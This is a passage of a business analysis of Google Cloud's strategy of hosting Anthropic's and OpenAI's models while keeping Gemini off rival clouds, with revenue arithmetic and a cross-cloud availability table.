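The missing features matter mostly to developers. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists missing features including Claude's built-in tools for running code and fetching web pages, and Anthropic's service for hosting agents. Google also decides when to retire old models from its version, and charges 10% more to keep requests within a region such as the European Union.

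In return, Google Cloud offers "in-boundary data processing" and connections to its other products. An electricity supplier that has approved only Google to handle its customers' records would probably choose Google's version, while a start-up that wants every new Claude feature on the first day would choose Anthropic's. On Anthropic's page, one company that builds AI agents cites first-day access to new features, and adds that it could keep its existing Google access controls and use up its Google commitment.

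Google could earn much less from the version Anthropic runs. If the ordinary Marketplace terms apply, Google keeps $3 of every $100 the customer spends. Anthropic also pays for the machines, but they may be part of the capacity it has already promised to buy. If so, a new customer brings Google only the $3 per $100 and any spending on databases and storage, until Anthropic needs more capacity than it promised to buy.

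Google sells this version even though it competes with the one Google runs itself. Google gives up some control over the model but keeps the customer, which fits Gerstenhaber's remark about getting developers to bring their AI work to Google Cloud. But Anthropic may also have asked for the arrangement as part of the two companies' wider dealings, and Google had good reason to please a customer that owes it $121.3 billion.

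### Which motives carry over to OpenAI

When a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google gets a little of the lost profit back through its shares in Anthropic. Google has disclosed no stake in OpenAI, so it gets nothing back that way when a customer switches to GPT.

Google's interest as a supplier of computing partly applies to OpenAI too. OpenAI has rented computing from Google since 2025, including some of Google's TPU chips, according to BusinessGhana. If OpenAI sells more, it can rent more. But nobody has published a minimum that OpenAI owes Google, so outsiders can't tell whether this motive is nearly as strong as it is with Anthropic.

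The remaining motives, such as selling storage and databases alongside the model, apply to both companies. Google also sells models from the French company Mistral, in which it has no known stake, so it evidently doesn't require a stake in a company to sell that company's models.

Google is the only one of the three hyperscalers that sells GPT without a known stake in OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion. Google presumably expects its deal with OpenAI to pay for itself through the cloud business.

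### OpenAI on AWS and Claude on Azure

When AWS began offering OpenAI's models in April, Matt Garman gave much the same reason that Google and OpenAI gave in October. Fried reports that Amazon has since added more OpenAI models and services to Bedrock, its equivalent of Model Garden. Customers were probably using the first ones if Amazon chose to add more, but without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether any of the business came from Google Cloud.

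Claude's sales give a rough idea of how large the business of selling AI models through clouds can become. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion, spread over several clouds. Marketplaces will probably bring in a smaller share of revenue for OpenAI, which earns a lot from people who pay for ChatGPT directly.

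Microsoft sells Claude too. In November 2025 it announced that it would offer Claude in Foundry, Azure's model catalogue, and that customers could pay for it with their Azure spending commitments. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, and Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft began selling the models of OpenAI's main competitor while it still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and a large stake in the company.

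Amazon is in a similar position. It makes its own Nova models, is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and sells both Claude and GPT. It also keeps expanding where customers can use Claude. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* that approved government security teams could use its latest models in AWS GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for sensitive US government work.

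By summer 2026, it had become normal for large cloud companies to host other companies' models. *Google Cloud expands Claude support on Agent Platform* (Mitchell, 2026) linked Google's July expansion of its Claude service to growing competition among the large clouds to host such models.

Azure, AWS and Oracle offered GPT before Google Cloud did, which makes it more plausible that Google feared losing new projects to them.

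The six-month gap between AWS and Google is harder to interpret. If Google had been losing many customers because it didn't offer GPT, it would have wanted to move quickly. But it needed OpenAI's agreement and enough chips, and neither company has said when the talks began. Amazon's investment in OpenAI may be the reason AWS got the models first.

### Where customers can buy Gemini

Google claims to be the only hyperscaler with all three leading closed models. AWS and Azure already sold Claude and GPT, so the claim depends entirely on neither of them selling Gemini.

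Amazon and Microsoft almost certainly don't sell Gemini. Google made a claim in October 2026 that either company could have refuted by pointing to Gemini in its catalogue, and neither has announced that it sells the model. In January 2026, Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partner* page also described Oracle as the "first hyperscaler aside from Google Cloud Platform" to offer Gemini as a managed service.

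Oracle's cloud is much smaller than the other three, and many people wouldn't call it a hyperscaler. But it sells Gemini and, since June, OpenAI's models. If it added Claude, Google's claim would be true only if Oracle didn't count as a hyperscaler.

There is no public record of Amazon or Microsoft asking for Gemini, or of Google refusing. In December 2025, AWS added several models to Bedrock from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, which other companies can offer without negotiating with Google. Amazon is evidently willing to sell Google's models, and it already sells GPT and Claude, which compete with its own Nova models, so it would probably accept Gemini on reasonable terms. Most likely, Google either doesn't offer Gemini to AWS or asks for terms that Amazon won't accept.

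Google apparently doesn't offer Gemini through AWS. If so, customer choice can't be the whole reason Google Cloud sells rival models, because a retailer that keeps its systems on AWS might want to use Gemini alongside Claude for the same reasons that a Google Cloud customer might want GPT.

Both decisions make sense if Google wants to draw customers to its cloud. Customers have one less reason to leave if Google sells GPT, and AWS customers have a reason to use Google Cloud if they can't get Gemini on AWS. Google Cloud (2025) lists its "world-class models" among the reasons customers choose it. The Decoder recommended a similar strategy in 2023, combining a broad catalogue with one exclusive model. Microsoft lost its exclusive model in April 2026, while Google still has Gemini, which neither of its largest competitors can sell.

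Kurian could fairly reply that he promised choice to Google's customers, not to Amazon's. The retailer can still use Gemini, because software running on AWS can send requests to Google's API. But it needs an account with Google and a second set of controls, which is the inconvenience Google says it spares its own customers by selling them GPT.

### Other reasons to keep Gemini off AWS and Azure

Google could cite its chips as a reason not to offer Gemini on Amazon's cloud. It runs Gemini on TPUs, and Kurian told Axios in 2023 that building both the model and its infrastructure made Gemini cheaper and better. Gemini might cost more or run more slowly on Amazon's machines.

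Google can still sell Gemini elsewhere, even if that is true. At its April 2025 conference, it presented versions of Gemini for Nvidia and Dell systems in customers' own buildings (IT Brew, 2025). So Gemini can run outside Google's data centres, and probably without TPUs.

Google could also run Gemini on its own machines and have Amazon handle only the sale, much as Google bills customers for the Claude service that Anthropic runs itself. Oracle seems to have a similar arrangement. When it announced the Gemini deal in August 2025, it planned to connect its own AI service to Google's Vertex AI, so Google most likely still processes the requests. Such an arrangement with Amazon would also let Google keep Gemini's weights to itself, which removes another possible objection.

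Google first sold Gemini to businesses in December 2023 and kept it off AWS and Azure even when computing was less scarce, so the shortage doesn't fully explain the decision. It is a better explanation for 2026, when Google was already limiting how much Gemini it supplied to Meta and AWS customers would have added to the demand. But if Amazon ran Gemini on its own chips, Google would gain capacity.

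The cost of losing customers explains better why Google would say yes to Oracle and no to Amazon. Suppose Google would make $25 of profit on each $100 of Gemini that another cloud sold, another invented figure. If the buyer would otherwise have moved the whole project to Google Cloud, Google gives up the $80 it would have made there, as in the earlier example. If the buyer would otherwise not have used Gemini at all, Google gains the full $25. Calling the share of buyers in the first group t, Google's average gain per $100 is:

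**25 − 80t**

Google gains as long as t is below about 31%. Oracle's customers often come for its databases, and few would move to Google just for Gemini. If t is 10% for Oracle, Google makes $17 on each sale. AWS is a much closer substitute for Google Cloud, and many large companies already use both. If t is 50% for AWS, Google loses $15 on each sale.

Companies with large cloud businesses, including Google, mostly keep their own best models on their own platforms while also selling other companies' models. Amazon, for example, sells its Nova models through AWS and hasn't put them in Google's Model Garden. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have a large cloud business to protect, and they sell through almost any company that can reach customers.

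The table gives the latest date with evidence of each offering. The entries for Gemini on AWS and Azure are based mainly on Google's claim to be the only hyperscaler with all three.

| Cloud | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Private preview (October 2026) | Yes (November 2026) | Yes (November 2026) |
| AWS | Yes (October 2026) | Yes (November 2026) | No (October 2026) |
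| Microsoft Azure | Yes (October 2026) | Yes (November 2025) | No (October 2026) |
| Oracle | Yes (June 2026) | None announced | Yes (January 2026) |
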